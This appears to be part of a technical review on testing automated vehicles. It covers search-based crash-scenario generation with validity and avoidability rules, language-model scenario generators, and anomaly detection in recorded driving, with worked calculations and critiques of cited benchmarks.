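One remedy is to penalise improbable behaviour. At each time step, adaptive stress testing subtracts from the search's score a number that measures how far the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors are from their typical values. If the accelerations and errors follow a bell curve, a value three standard deviations from the mean is about 90 times less likely than the mean. The search therefore favours crashes that need only ordinary movements and small errors.

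But probable crashes can still be unavoidable. The original method that Corso, Du and colleagues tested already included this penalty, yet the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash it found. In one example, the car slowed down as a pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side.

They then added Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. A crash counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the time. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had behaved improperly in over a quarter of the time steps. In one of these crashes, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, a weakness that engineers can fix.

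A crash that another road user caused may still be avoidable, though. For example, a car with right of way may have time to stop for someone who crosses illegally. If testers discard every crash that someone else caused, they won't learn whether the car fails to stop when it could.

Humeniuk and colleagues built validity rules about the other driver's behaviour into Dynasto's search itself. Dynasto combines reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm, rather than using Bayesian optimisation, and runs in a simulated two-lane motorway with one other car.

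In the first stage, a program learns to drive the other car. At each of up to 40 steps, it can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It earns points for getting closer than a safe distance and 30 more for a valid crash, but loses points for an invalid one. In the second stage, a genetic algorithm replays the recorded manoeuvres from new starting positions, speeds and lanes, and the ego vehicle reacts anew each time.

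A crash is invalid if the other car cut in or braked at less than the safe distance, or accelerated into the ego vehicle from behind. For two cars in the same lane, the safe distance in metres is

d = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2 × 5) + 0.2 × v₁ + 5.

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the car ahead, both in m/s. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and that the follower reacts in 0.2 s, and it adds a 5 m margin. If both drive at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 m.

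With a budget of 4,000 runs, Dynasto found 60 to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. Rewarding only valid crashes also helped. An earlier reinforcement learning method that rewarded all crashes equally found fewer valid ones than a plain genetic algorithm, but the version with validity rules found more.

The gain in variety is less clear. When Humeniuk and colleagues chose the second stage's starting conditions at random, they found fewer failures, but the number of failure modes fell by only about a tenth, a drop that was not statistically significant. Varying the starting conditions seems to have mattered more for variety than how the program chose them.

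The failure modes point to specific weaknesses. The ego vehicle changed lanes into a car beside it, failed to brake for a slowing car ahead, or merged so closely in front of another car that the other car hit it from behind. However, both driving systems were networks trained in the same simple two-dimensional simulator, and each scenario had only two vehicles. We therefore can't infer from the count of 12 how many failure modes a commercial system has.

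The safe-distance rule can also discard useful crashes. In the cut-in example, with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, the formula requires a gap of 61 m. The rule would therefore class a crash after a cut-in at 40 m as invalid, even if it happened because a camera missed the other car in glare. But the braking assumed in that example would have left 26.7 m between the cars. The formula requires a larger gap because it allows for the car ahead braking to a stop.

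Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe a trade-off between validity and criticality. A search with loose rules tends to find implausible crashes, while one with overly strict rules can miss genuine edge cases.

**Could a competent driver have avoided the crash?** Testers can also let the search run freely and check each crash afterwards. Ghazal and colleagues call a crash avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They calculate the stopping distance as v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, where v is the vehicle's speed in m/s. By this test, 40% of the crashes were avoidable in one set-up and 80% in another where the ego vehicle chose its speed differently.

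They describe the result as weak evidence that a crash reveals a fixable weakness. The two-second window is one reason for caution. A car that drives into a stationary lorry at 30 m/s without braking is 60 m away two seconds before impact, but it needs 70.7 m to stop. Unless there is free space beside it, the crash counts as unavoidable, even if the lorry was visible for the previous ten seconds.

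*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. This is reasonable at the 3 m/s the paper assumes. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs five seconds to stop, so three seconds of visibility would often be too short.

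A more direct approach is to put a simulated human driver in the same situation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) calculates the probability that a skilled and attentive driver cannot avoid a collision, and finds that the result depends strongly on the driver model. In the cut-in, a driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² avoids the crash at any gap above 13.3 m, but one who takes a second to react needs 18.3 m. At a gap of 15 m, only the first driver would avoid the crash.

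The search can also aim for this limit from the start. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that rewards collisions the vehicle could almost have avoided, which is similar to searching for the performance boundary.

### Only what someone thought to vary

If a logical scenario has no parameter for the position of the sun, no search over it will reveal that glare blinds the camera. Diversity penalties don't help, because they only spread the tests within the existing parameters.

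A language model doesn't necessarily remove this limit. In Teach-to-Crash, one language model writes the scenarios and a more capable one gives it new directions when progress stalls. But the scenarios can only place vehicles in eight cells around the ego vehicle, at speeds of 0 to 60 mph, so neither model can add a falling load. Martin and colleagues also tested an aircraft detector, using 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. People chose all the categories and values, and the paper leaves an open vocabulary to future work.

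Recorded driving can supply situations that nobody foresaw. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo, which operates robotaxis, builds its list of test scenarios from crash databases, recordings of human driving and its own earlier tests. The company also adds conflicts that the list lacks, but only after they occur in road tests or simulations.

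Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, instead use language models to write new scenes based on how a particular driving network fails. They argue that a score hides the cause of a crash, because late recognition of a vehicle and hesitant steering can produce the same score. For each video frame, their program measures

- which parts of the image influenced the network's decision, and how much of that influence came from irrelevant areas such as the sky
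- how uncertain the network was about steering, throttle and braking
- how abruptly its commands changed from the previous frame.

A model that can interpret images and text then examines the most suspicious stretches of driving and writes a diagnosis. A language model turns the diagnosis into a plan for a new scene, covering the road layout, the other vehicles and their timing. The program rejects or repairs scenes that can't run in the simulator, break the laws of physics or violate traffic rules. Finally, Do and colleagues retrain the driving network on the accepted scenes and repeat the process.

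Before retraining, four driving networks completed 22 to 37% of the test scenarios without an infraction, on average. After retraining with SPHINX, they completed 86 to 93%, compared with 58 to 70% after retraining with the better of two other language-model methods. The test set pooled critical scenarios from all three methods, so some test scenarios came from the same generator as the training scenes.

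These results show that the new scenes were useful for training, but not that SPHINX found failures nobody had thought of. The test scenarios were cut-ins, sudden braking, parked cars pulling out, collisions at junctions and wrong-way drivers, all of which an engineer could have written as logical scenarios. Do and colleagues don't report how many new kinds of failure they discovered. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which testers of a black-box system don't have.

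The wrong-way drivers also show how hard it is to write validity rules. The paper gives another vehicle driving the wrong way as an example of a scene its traffic-rule filter should exclude. But real drivers do sometimes enter a motorway in the wrong direction, and a tester may want to know how the system responds.

### When genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning fit better

When simulations run quickly, Bayesian optimisation can use more computing time choosing the runs than it saves. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to 4,000 runs, the number allowed in Dynasto, takes about 2,400 times as much computation as fitting one to 300. A genetic algorithm doesn't need to fit such a model and can run a whole generation of scenarios in parallel.

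Genetic algorithms also suit scenarios with many parameters, including choices such as which lane to use, because they don't need a model of how similar two scenarios are. Ghazal and colleagues compared their language models with a genetic algorithm that used the same grid of positions. The genetic algorithm found 179 collisions per simulated hour and the language models found 136, but the genetic algorithm's results varied much more. Genetic algorithms can also do well with few parameters, as they did in the Tongji University tests, which used six.

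Reinforcement learning has the clearest advantage when the danger depends on how other road users react over time. In Dynasto, the other car chooses from five actions at each of 40 steps, which gives about 9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have to fix the whole sequence before the run and would get one score at the end. Reinforcement learning can learn a rule for responding to what the ego vehicle does, with feedback at every step. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that reinforcement learning with neural networks discovered more probable failures, and did so more efficiently, than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions.

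This learning takes many runs. Dynasto's first stage used 3,000, which would take 50 hours at one minute each, compared with five hours for a 300-run Bayesian search. If a traffic model already generates realistic reactions, the search may need to choose only a few parameters, as in the tests where Bayesian optimisation chose only the other driver's target position.

The methods can also be combined. Dynasto's second stage has 11 parameters and gives one score per run, so Bayesian optimisation could replace its genetic algorithm if the simulations were slow. Humeniuk and colleagues did not try this.

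## How does anomaly detection pick unusual scenes out of recorded driving?

Anomaly detection gives each scene in a recording an anomaly score, so that engineers can examine only the scenes with the highest scores or with scores above a threshold. They need this because test fleets record far more than people can watch. At ten frames per second, 1,000 hours of driving contain 36 million frames.

### Types and levels of anomaly

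*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), the general survey that Yang and colleagues cited, defines an anomaly as a pattern that does not conform to expected normal behaviour, and distinguishes three types of anomaly.

A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual compared with all the other data, such as a car travelling at 70 m/s. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. A speed of 30 m/s is normal on a motorway but not in a residential street, so a program that receives speeds without locations can't find this anomaly. A collective anomaly is a group of related items that is unusual as a group, even if each item is ordinary, such as six lane changes by one driver in 20 seconds.

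*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is faulty | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The whole setting differs from the training data | Heavy snow, traffic on the left after a trip through the Channel Tunnel |
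| Object | An unknown kind of object appears | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known objects appear in an unusual place or number | A fallen tree on the road, a demonstration |
| Scenario | The pattern only emerges over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

The scene level contains contextual anomalies (the tree) and collective ones (the demonstration). It also includes a rush-hour traffic jam, the kind of entry that Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann criticised. The scenario level includes familiar but risky situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, which a detector of rare events would normally miss.

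Breitenstein and colleagues favour training most detectors on normal driving alone, because a detector trained on examples of corner cases may find only similar ones. But fleet recordings rarely come with labels, so developers often assume that nearly everything in them is normal. Chandola and colleagues warn that detectors raise many false alarms if anomalies are more common than assumed.

### Sensor data and motion

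A detector can look for anomalies in the sensor data or in the movements of road users. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) covers methods for camera images, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and lists of detected objects.

Anomalies in sensor data can mislead the system even if everyone drives normally. *SAVANT* (2025) shows real images of a moon that resembles a traffic light, a truck carrying traffic lights and a billboard displaying a stop sign. Rain can also degrade the data as a whole. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a lidar method that measures how much a scan differs from scans made in dry weather. In simulated tests, the correlation between its score and the rain's intensity reached 0.82.

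To find unusual motion, the detector usually receives the position of each road user several times a second, sometimes with a map. These data leave out appearance, so the detector may not distinguish a horse trotting at 4 m/s from a slow cyclist. But they show behaviour that a single image can't, such as a driver starting a turn and then abandoning it.

Fixed limits on time to collision or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) can miss serious anomalies. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of wrong-way driving. A driver who goes the wrong way at a steady speed on an empty road has zero jerk and nobody to collide with. Detectors that learn from data use four main mechanisms to find anomalies that such limits miss.

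### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then produces an approximate reconstruction of the input from them. After training on normal driving, it should reconstruct common patterns well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the distance between the input and the reconstruction.

In *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) gave an autoencoder 1.6-second segments of a car's track. Each segment had 16 positions, or 32 coordinates, which the network compressed into 16 numbers. They also tried a much simpler model that needs no training and assumes the car keeps the velocity it had between the first two positions.

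Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² throughout the window. At the last position, 1.5 seconds after the first, it is 6.3 m behind where the simple model predicts. A car making an ordinary turn at 5 m/s with a radius of 10 m ends up 2.6 m from its predicted position, although nothing is wrong. A wrong-way driver who goes straight at a steady speed has an error of zero.

An autoencoder can learn that turns are normal, which removes the false alarm, but it still can't recognise the wrong-way driver from the track alone. Wiederer and colleagues express positions relative to the car's location and direction, so the wrong-way driver's track is identical to that of anyone driving straight ahead. The detector needs the map or the tracks of other vehicles to tell them apart.

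Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, supply both and also give part of the compressed description a fixed meaning. Three of its ten numbers describe whether the car goes straight, left or right, one describes how closely it follows the car ahead, and the other six have no fixed meaning. The researchers designed the method mainly to detect tracks that someone has altered slightly to mislead the system's forecasts. These tracks look almost normal to a person.

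### Prediction error

A trajectory model forecasts where a road user will go next, and the detector uses the distance between the forecast and the actual track as the anomaly score. The model forecasts the movement without seeing it, whereas an autoencoder receives the whole track and only has to compress and rebuild it. Breitenstein and colleagues recommend prediction for the scenario level, where they consider pure reconstruction less reliable.

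The main weakness is that ordinary driving can be hard to predict. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) notes that forecasts fail in familiar but uncertain situations as well as unfamiliar ones. Suppose half the cars on a motorway take an exit, and three seconds later their paths are 4 m from those of the cars that stay. A model that forecasts the midpoint will be 2 m off for every car, so they will all look equally unusual.

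The paper's method therefore measures the scene's unfamiliarity and the forecast's uncertainty separately. At the exit, uncertainty should be high but unfamiliarity low. A detector can also forecast several possible paths and measure how far the actual path is from the nearest one, although a model that forecasts enough paths will eventually include some abnormal ones.

### Density and one-class models

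A density model estimates how common each kind of driving is in the training data and flags whatever is rare. Suppose the model uses only speed, and motorway speeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s. The anomaly score can then be the negative logarithm of the density, measured from its value at the mean. This score is 2 for a car at 36 m/s and 12.5 for one at 15 m/s. In heavy traffic, however, 15 m/s is normal, so the model also needs data on the surrounding cars.

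A whole scene contains too many numbers to describe with a simple curve. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2022) first uses an autoencoder to compress the tracks of all vehicles, and then estimates the density of the compressed descriptions. *Conditional Flow Matching* instead estimates the density of a whole path at once, because a probability built up step by step shrinks as the path gets longer, and a long ordinary path can then look rarer than a short strange one. For example, if every step has a probability of 90%, an eight-second path with 80 steps has a probability of only 0.02%.

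One-class models learn only a boundary around normal data, without estimating its density. Deep support vector data description, one such model, trains a network to place the descriptions of normal scenes close to a single centre. A new scene's anomaly score is its distance from that centre. A network trained only for this could place every scene at the centre, including abnormal ones. Wiederer and colleagues also trained their network to reconstruct the tracks, which discourages it from discarding so much information.

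Both approaches depend on what the compact description keeps. If the description leaves out lane direction, no density or distance calculated from it can reveal a wrong-way driver.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest picks out scenes that are easy to separate from the rest, without building a model of normal driving. Its input is a table with one row per scene and columns such as the hardest braking, the shortest time to collision and the car's sideways position. The program picks a random column and a random value between that column's lowest and highest, then splits the scenes into two groups at that value. It keeps splitting each group until every scene is alone. According to Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, anomalies tend to need fewer splits because they are few and different from the rest.

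One set of random cuts, known as a tree, proves little because an ordinary scene can end up alone by luck. The program therefore builds many trees and averages the number of cuts, or path length, for each scene. The anomaly score is

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(m)).

Here E[h] is the scene's average path length, m is the number of scenes used to build each tree, and c(m) is the average path length expected for that many scenes:

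c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1)/m.

H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln(i) + 0.577. With 256 scenes per tree, c is about 10.24. A scene that takes 4 cuts on average scores 2^(−4/10.24) = 0.76, one that takes 10.24 scores 0.50, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies. If every scene scores about 0.5, none stands out.

Building each tree from a small random sample makes the method fast and helps it detect repeated anomalies. If a fleet passes the same confusing roadworks 500 times, those scenes form a cluster that takes many cuts to break up. A sample of 256 scenes from a large collection will include few or none of them.

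Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, found that isolation forest is less sensitive to anomalies that lie between groups of normal data. They derived an exact formula for the average path length when the table has one column. The following example applies the formula to the sideways positions of cars on a two-lane road.

Six cars drive close to the middle of their lanes, at −0.2, 0, 0.2, 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7 m. A seventh straddles the lane marking at 1.75 m. Isolating it takes 2.4 cuts on average, only slightly fewer than the 2.8 for the most easily isolated of the other cars. If the seventh car were instead on the hard shoulder at 5.25 m, just as far from its nearest neighbour, it would take only 1.9 cuts, and the lowest average among the others would still be 2.8. The seventh car is easier to isolate there because a single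 cut can separate a car at the edge, whereas a car in the middle needs a cut on each side.

Zheng and colleagues compared the isolation forest with a detector that measures the average distance to the nearest neighbours. With two neighbours, that detector would score the two positions almost equally, at 1.55 and 1.65 m. But the user has to choose the number of neighbours, and Zheng and colleagues found the isolation forest's settings more adaptable.

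The forest also uses only the numbers someone chose to describe each scene, so, like a simulator search, it can miss anything nobody thought to include.

### A benchmark with one abnormal driver

Wiederer and colleagues tested reconstruction and one-class methods on the same data in their 2022 benchmark, R-U-MAAD. The detectors learned without labels from about 206,000 recorded urban traffic sequences in the Argoverse dataset. Real anomalies are rare and dangerous to stage, so the researchers created the test set by replaying other recordings in a simulator. A person took control of one car with a keyboard while the others followed their recorded tracks.

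This produced 80 normal sequences and 80 abnormal ones, which cover 13 classes, including wrong-way driving, tailgating, leaving the road and abandoning a turn. People labelled each time step, so a detector had to identify when the behaviour was abnormal as well as in which sequence. About 20% of the time steps were abnormal. A person also drove the car in the normal sequences, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising keyboard control.

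The table shows seven of the eleven methods. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises how well a method finds abnormal time steps without false alarms, across all thresholds, and guessing would give about 20%. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random abnormal time step has a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Other vehicles | Map | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
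|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | No | 47.2% | 72.3% |
| Autoencoder | No | No | 59.2% | 76.6% |
| Autoencoder | Yes | No | 59.7% | 76.8% |
| Autoencoder | Yes | Yes | 57.2% | 75.3% |
| Autoencoder with one-class boundary (support vector machine) | No | No | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Autoencoder with one-class boundary (support vector machine) | Yes | Yes | 51.9% | 72.9% |
| Autoencoder with distance from a centre | Yes | Yes | 53.1% | 72.3% |

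The plain autoencoders did best, but only modestly better than the constant-velocity model. One of the support vector machines did no better than chance, measured by area under the ROC curve, even though Wiederer and colleagues had tuned it on a fifth of the labelled test data.

More surprisingly, information about other vehicles and the map hardly helped. The autoencoder that received only the car's own track did about as well as those that received more, even though at least 86% of the abnormal time steps belonged to classes that are abnormal because of the car's relation to other vehicles or the road. Many of these manoeuvres also involve sharp braking or steering, which is visible in the track. A further reason may be that the network can rebuild the track from the track itself, so training does little to make it use the map. Wiederer and colleagues suggest new training objectives to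 address this.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. At the threshold that caught 95% of the abnormal time steps, even the best method also flagged 76% of the normal ones. Suppose that one time step in a thousand is abnormal in real recordings. Among a million time steps, this threshold would flag 950 abnormal ones and about 759,000 normal ones, so an engineer would have to check about 800 flagged time steps, on average, to find one anomaly. A higher threshold would reduce the work but miss more anomalies.

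These scores are from 2022 and don't cover newer models. The ranking also depends on the type of road. *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (2023) compared methods on MAAD, an older dataset with two vehicles on a straight two-lane highway. The constant-velocity model had a ROC area of 83.1%, compared with 74.8% for the autoencoder that includes other vehicles. Constant velocity describes normal driving well on a straight road but not at urban junctions. One network scored 72.5% with prediction error and 56.2% with reconstruction error, although the prediction score varied widely between training runs.

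### Inside the vehicle or afterwards

Breitenstein and colleagues describe two uses for a corner case detector. Inside the vehicle, it can warn the driving system of a situation the system may not understand. Offline, engineers can run it over stored recordings to select data for training and testing. Searching for test scenarios requires only the offline use, which is easier in several ways.

A detector in the vehicle has to keep up with the sensors. Bogdoll and colleagues generally count a method as suitable if it processes more than ten frames per second. Some of the camera methods they list reach 13 or 18, but methods that run a network many times on each frame to measure its uncertainty are often too slow. A slow method can still be used offline, given more computers or more time.

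An offline detector can also use what happened later in the recording. If a model forecasts three seconds ahead, its error can be measured only after those three seconds, when a car at 30 m/s has travelled another 90 m. That delay may be too long for a live warning, but it doesn't matter when searching recorded driving.

False alarms also do less harm offline. In the vehicle, one could cause needless braking, while an engineer reviewing recordings can discard it. But engineers have limited time, and if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of the 36 million frames in 1,000 hours of driving, they still have 360,000 false alarms to check. They can keep the work manageable by ranking the scenes and reviewing only the top few hundred, though they then miss anomalies further down the list.

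### From a flagged scene to a test

Testers have to rebuild a flagged recording in a simulator before they can use it as a test, and they cannot judge from its anomaly score whether the scene is dangerous.

Suppose a detector flags a recording in which a van reverses along a motorway exit. The testers take the shape of the road from a map and the starting positions and speeds from the recording. They describe the van's behaviour with a few parameters, such as its reversing speed and its distance from the ego vehicle when it starts to reverse. The recording gives one value for each, perhaps 2 m/s and 60 m, which makes a single concrete scenario. The testers turn it into a logical scenario by choosing ranges around these values, such as 1 to 4 m/s and 20 to 100 m. Bayesian optimisation can then search those ranges for the worst outcome.

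Some scenes are harder to rebuild. A simulator that gives the driving system a perfect list of nearby objects can't reproduce a problem caused by the moon looking like a traffic light. The simulator has to generate realistic camera images instead. Recordings also leave out whatever the sensors could not see. In the example of the person who steps out from behind a trailer, the testers have to guess the person's earlier position and walking speed.

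The other road users are a further difficulty. The simplest method is to replay their recorded tracks, as Wiederer and colleagues did, assuming that the abnormal driving happens before the neighbouring vehicles can react. This assumption is reasonable for a short sequence that a detector only observes, but poor for a driving test that lasts many seconds, because the system under test may behave differently from the car in the recording.

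For example, suppose the recorded car passed the van without braking, with another car 30 m behind it and both travelling at 20 m/s, but the system under test brakes at 6 m/s². The replayed car behind keeps going at 20 m/s and hits the ego vehicle after 3.2 seconds, at a closing speed of 19 m/s. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked just as hard would have stopped 10 m behind it. A replay can also hide a failure. If a driver in the recording made room for the original car, the replayed driver will make room again, even if the system under test arrives two seconds later or never signals.

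The other vehicles therefore need a model that makes them react, such as ProSim, the traffic simulator that Mondelli and colleagues used. Such models learn mostly from ordinary traffic, so their reactions may be least reliable in the scenes that a detector flags. For example, few recordings show how drivers respond to a van reversing towards them. A compromise is to keep the van on its recorded path and let only the other vehicles react, although a real van driver might stop if a car approached.

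Testers can check the reconstruction by making the simulated ego vehicle follow the recording car's path. If the other road users then behave very differently from how they did on the road, the reconstruction is wrong even before the system under test takes over.

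## Are unusual scenes also dangerous ones?

Some unusual scenes are dangerous, but many are harmless, and danger often arises in common scenes too. Rarity, danger and failure of the system under test can each occur without the other two, and testers need a different measure for each.

| Property | Example in which it occurs alone | What a tester needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | A hot-air balloon lands in a field beside the road, and the car drives on as usual | Many recordings to compare the scene with |
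| Danger | At a busy junction, a driver turns across the car's path, and the car brakes in time | Positions and speeds, for a surrogate safety measure |
| Failure | The car rolls slowly into a closed gate | A run of the system under test |

Dangerous moments can be routine. In the dataset *FLUID* (2025), recorded at busy urban intersections, an interaction counts as a conflict only if the time to collision is 2 seconds or less. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report roughly two conflicts a minute between motor vehicles in this dataset, and that a quarter of all vehicles were involved in potential conflicts.

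Failures can also occur in ordinary, fairly harmless scenes. Waymo recalled the software of more than 1,200 robotaxis in 2025 because the vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025).

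In a more serious case, Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix. Stopped school buses are common on American roads, so a detector trained on fleet recordings would probably treat them as normal.

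### Prediction errors on a freeway

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) tests whether scenes that are hard to predict are also physically dangerous. It uses recordings of human drivers on a 640 m stretch of the US 101 freeway, cut into 28,982 five-second scenes, each with one car and up to six neighbours.

A transformer, a neural network that can relate the movements of all the vehicles to one another, predicted the second half of each scene from the first. Its predicted positions were off by 1.28 m on average. For every vehicle and time step, Lyu and colleagues added the position error to half the speed error, and used the largest sum as the scene's score. They gave these scores to an isolation forest, which flags values that a few random cuts can separate from the rest.

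Lyu and colleagues set the forest to flag 15% of scenes, and it flagged 2,832. This count therefore doesn't measure how many anomalies the traffic contained. Since 2,832 is 15% of about 18,900, the comparison apparently left out a third of the dataset.

They compared the result with two baselines. One flagged the 3,507 scenes in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. The other was a second isolation forest, which flagged 2,835 scenes using the lowest time to collision, smallest distance, largest speed difference and largest acceleration.

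| Baselines that also flagged the scene | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Both | 1,713 |
| Second isolation forest only | 512 |
| Time to collision only | 219 |
| Neither | 388 |

The first and third rows add up to 1,932 scenes, so 68% of the flagged scenes had a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. Among all scenes in the comparison, the share was at most about 19%. Scenes that are hard to predict are therefore much more likely than others to involve a close approach. But the method missed 1,575 close approaches, 45% of the total. These may be easy to predict for a model trained on this traffic because they are so common in it.

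Lyu and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the anomaly score and five safety measures. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the scenes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Safety measure | Rank correlation with anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Harsh closing ratio | 0.312 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.298 |
| Lowest time to collision | −0.235 |
| Smallest gap along the lane | −0.162 |
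| Sideways movement | 0.139 |

The two negative correlations are expected, because a shorter time or a smaller gap means more danger. All five correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranks. They are also slightly inflated, because Lyu and colleagues tried four ways of combining the errors and chose the largest error partly for its correlations with these measures. Averaging the errors over the whole scene reduced the first correlation to 0.088, probably because a dangerous moment lasts only a fraction of the scene.

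Lyu and colleagues say they expected moderate correlations because most safety measures compare only two vehicles at a time and can't fully represent risks from several vehicles or sideways movement. On this reading, the 388 scenes that neither baseline flagged contain dangers that the usual measures miss. In the scene they illustrate, a car drifts sideways and the driver behind brakes abruptly, although the time to collision stays above the limit.

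Xiong and colleagues also criticise time to collision because it covers only pairs of vehicles, and they found that it can signal danger late. In one recorded rear-end collision, it gave almost no warning until just before impact. Their own risk score, which multiplies the chance of a collision by its likely severity, rose steadily for about three seconds beforehand.

Many of the anomalies may be harmless. A driver who changes lanes abruptly on an empty road is hard to predict but endangers nobody. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that anomalies of this kind, which lead to no hazard, matter very little for driving safety.

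Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) provide some evidence for this reading in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*. They simulated 96 driving scenes and listed the 20 with the largest prediction errors and the 20 in which wrong predictions had most worsened the car's driving. The lists shared only seven scenes (35%), and two random lists would share about four. In one scene with a large error, the model kept predicting that a faraway car would change lanes, but this made little difference to how the automated car should drive.

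Some of the freeway anomalies may be data errors. Lyu and colleagues discarded a scene if a vehicle appeared to jump more than 10 m between consecutive frames, a tenth of a second apart. A false jump of 5 m, equivalent to 50 m/s, would stay in the data and could determine the whole score. They also report that the largest speed difference in a normal scene averaged 18.5 m/s (67 km/h). This is hard to believe for neighbouring cars on a freeway and suggests errors in the tracks or the units.

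Both readings predict weak correlations, so the correlations can't show which is right. Someone would have to watch the 388 scenes, which would take only about 32 minutes at normal speed, and compare them with a random sample. Until then, the figure of 388 shows only how many scenes the methods disagree on, not how many are dangerous. The recordings also contain no automated car, so they can't show which scenes a driving system would handle badly.

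Lyu and colleagues sorted the flagged scenes into four groups: unsteady following, sudden acceleration or braking, gradual sideways drift and abrupt sideways manoeuvres. A tester could still turn each group into a logical scenario and run the system in it.

### When the labels and the detector use the same features

In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) divided 100 hours of recordings from test drives on public roads in Europe into six-second windows. They described each window by features that included rain, glare, image blur, road condition, how well the car kept its lane, the risk of hitting another vehicle and the relative change in speed. Using relative change makes braking from 30 to 10 km/h (0.67) stand out more than braking from 200 to 180 km/h (0.1).

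The detector was a deep isolation forest. An ordinary isolation forest cuts one feature at a time, so it can need many cuts to isolate a window in which each value is common but the combination is rare. The deep version first passes the features through 50 neural networks with random, untrained weights, then builds six trees on the output of each. The networks mix the features, so a single cut can sometimes isolate an unusual combination.

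Nobody had labelled the recordings, so Le and colleagues wrote rules to create stand-in labels. The rules marked extreme changes in speed, odd combinations such as severe rain on a dry road, and risky combinations such as poor lane keeping in severe rain. In total, the rules marked 550 windows, about 2% of the data. The researchers then counted how many of each method's 100 highest-scoring windows had one of these labels.

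| Windows | Marked by the rules | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100, deep isolation forest | 84 | 16 |
| Top 100, ordinary isolation forest | 65 | 35 |
| 100 random windows | 12 | 88 |

Le and colleagues describe the first result as detecting 84% of the labelled anomalies, but 84% is the share of the top 100 windows that had a label. If there were 550 labelled windows, the top 100 contained only 15% of them. The last row is also puzzling, because if the rules marked 2% of the data, 100 random windows should contain about two marked ones. The chance of 12 or more is roughly one in a million. The comparison may have used looser rules or a different sample.

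A bigger problem is that the test is circular, because the rules use the same features as the detector. Suppose the features included the colour of the car ahead, and one rule marked pink cars as anomalies. Pink cars are rare, so an isolation forest would give them high scores and agree very well with the rule, though the colour has nothing to do with danger. Similarly, severe glare and a blurred image are both presumably uncommon, so a window with both is easy to isolate and also matches a rule. The agreement shows that the detector finds extreme values and combinations in its table, as designed.

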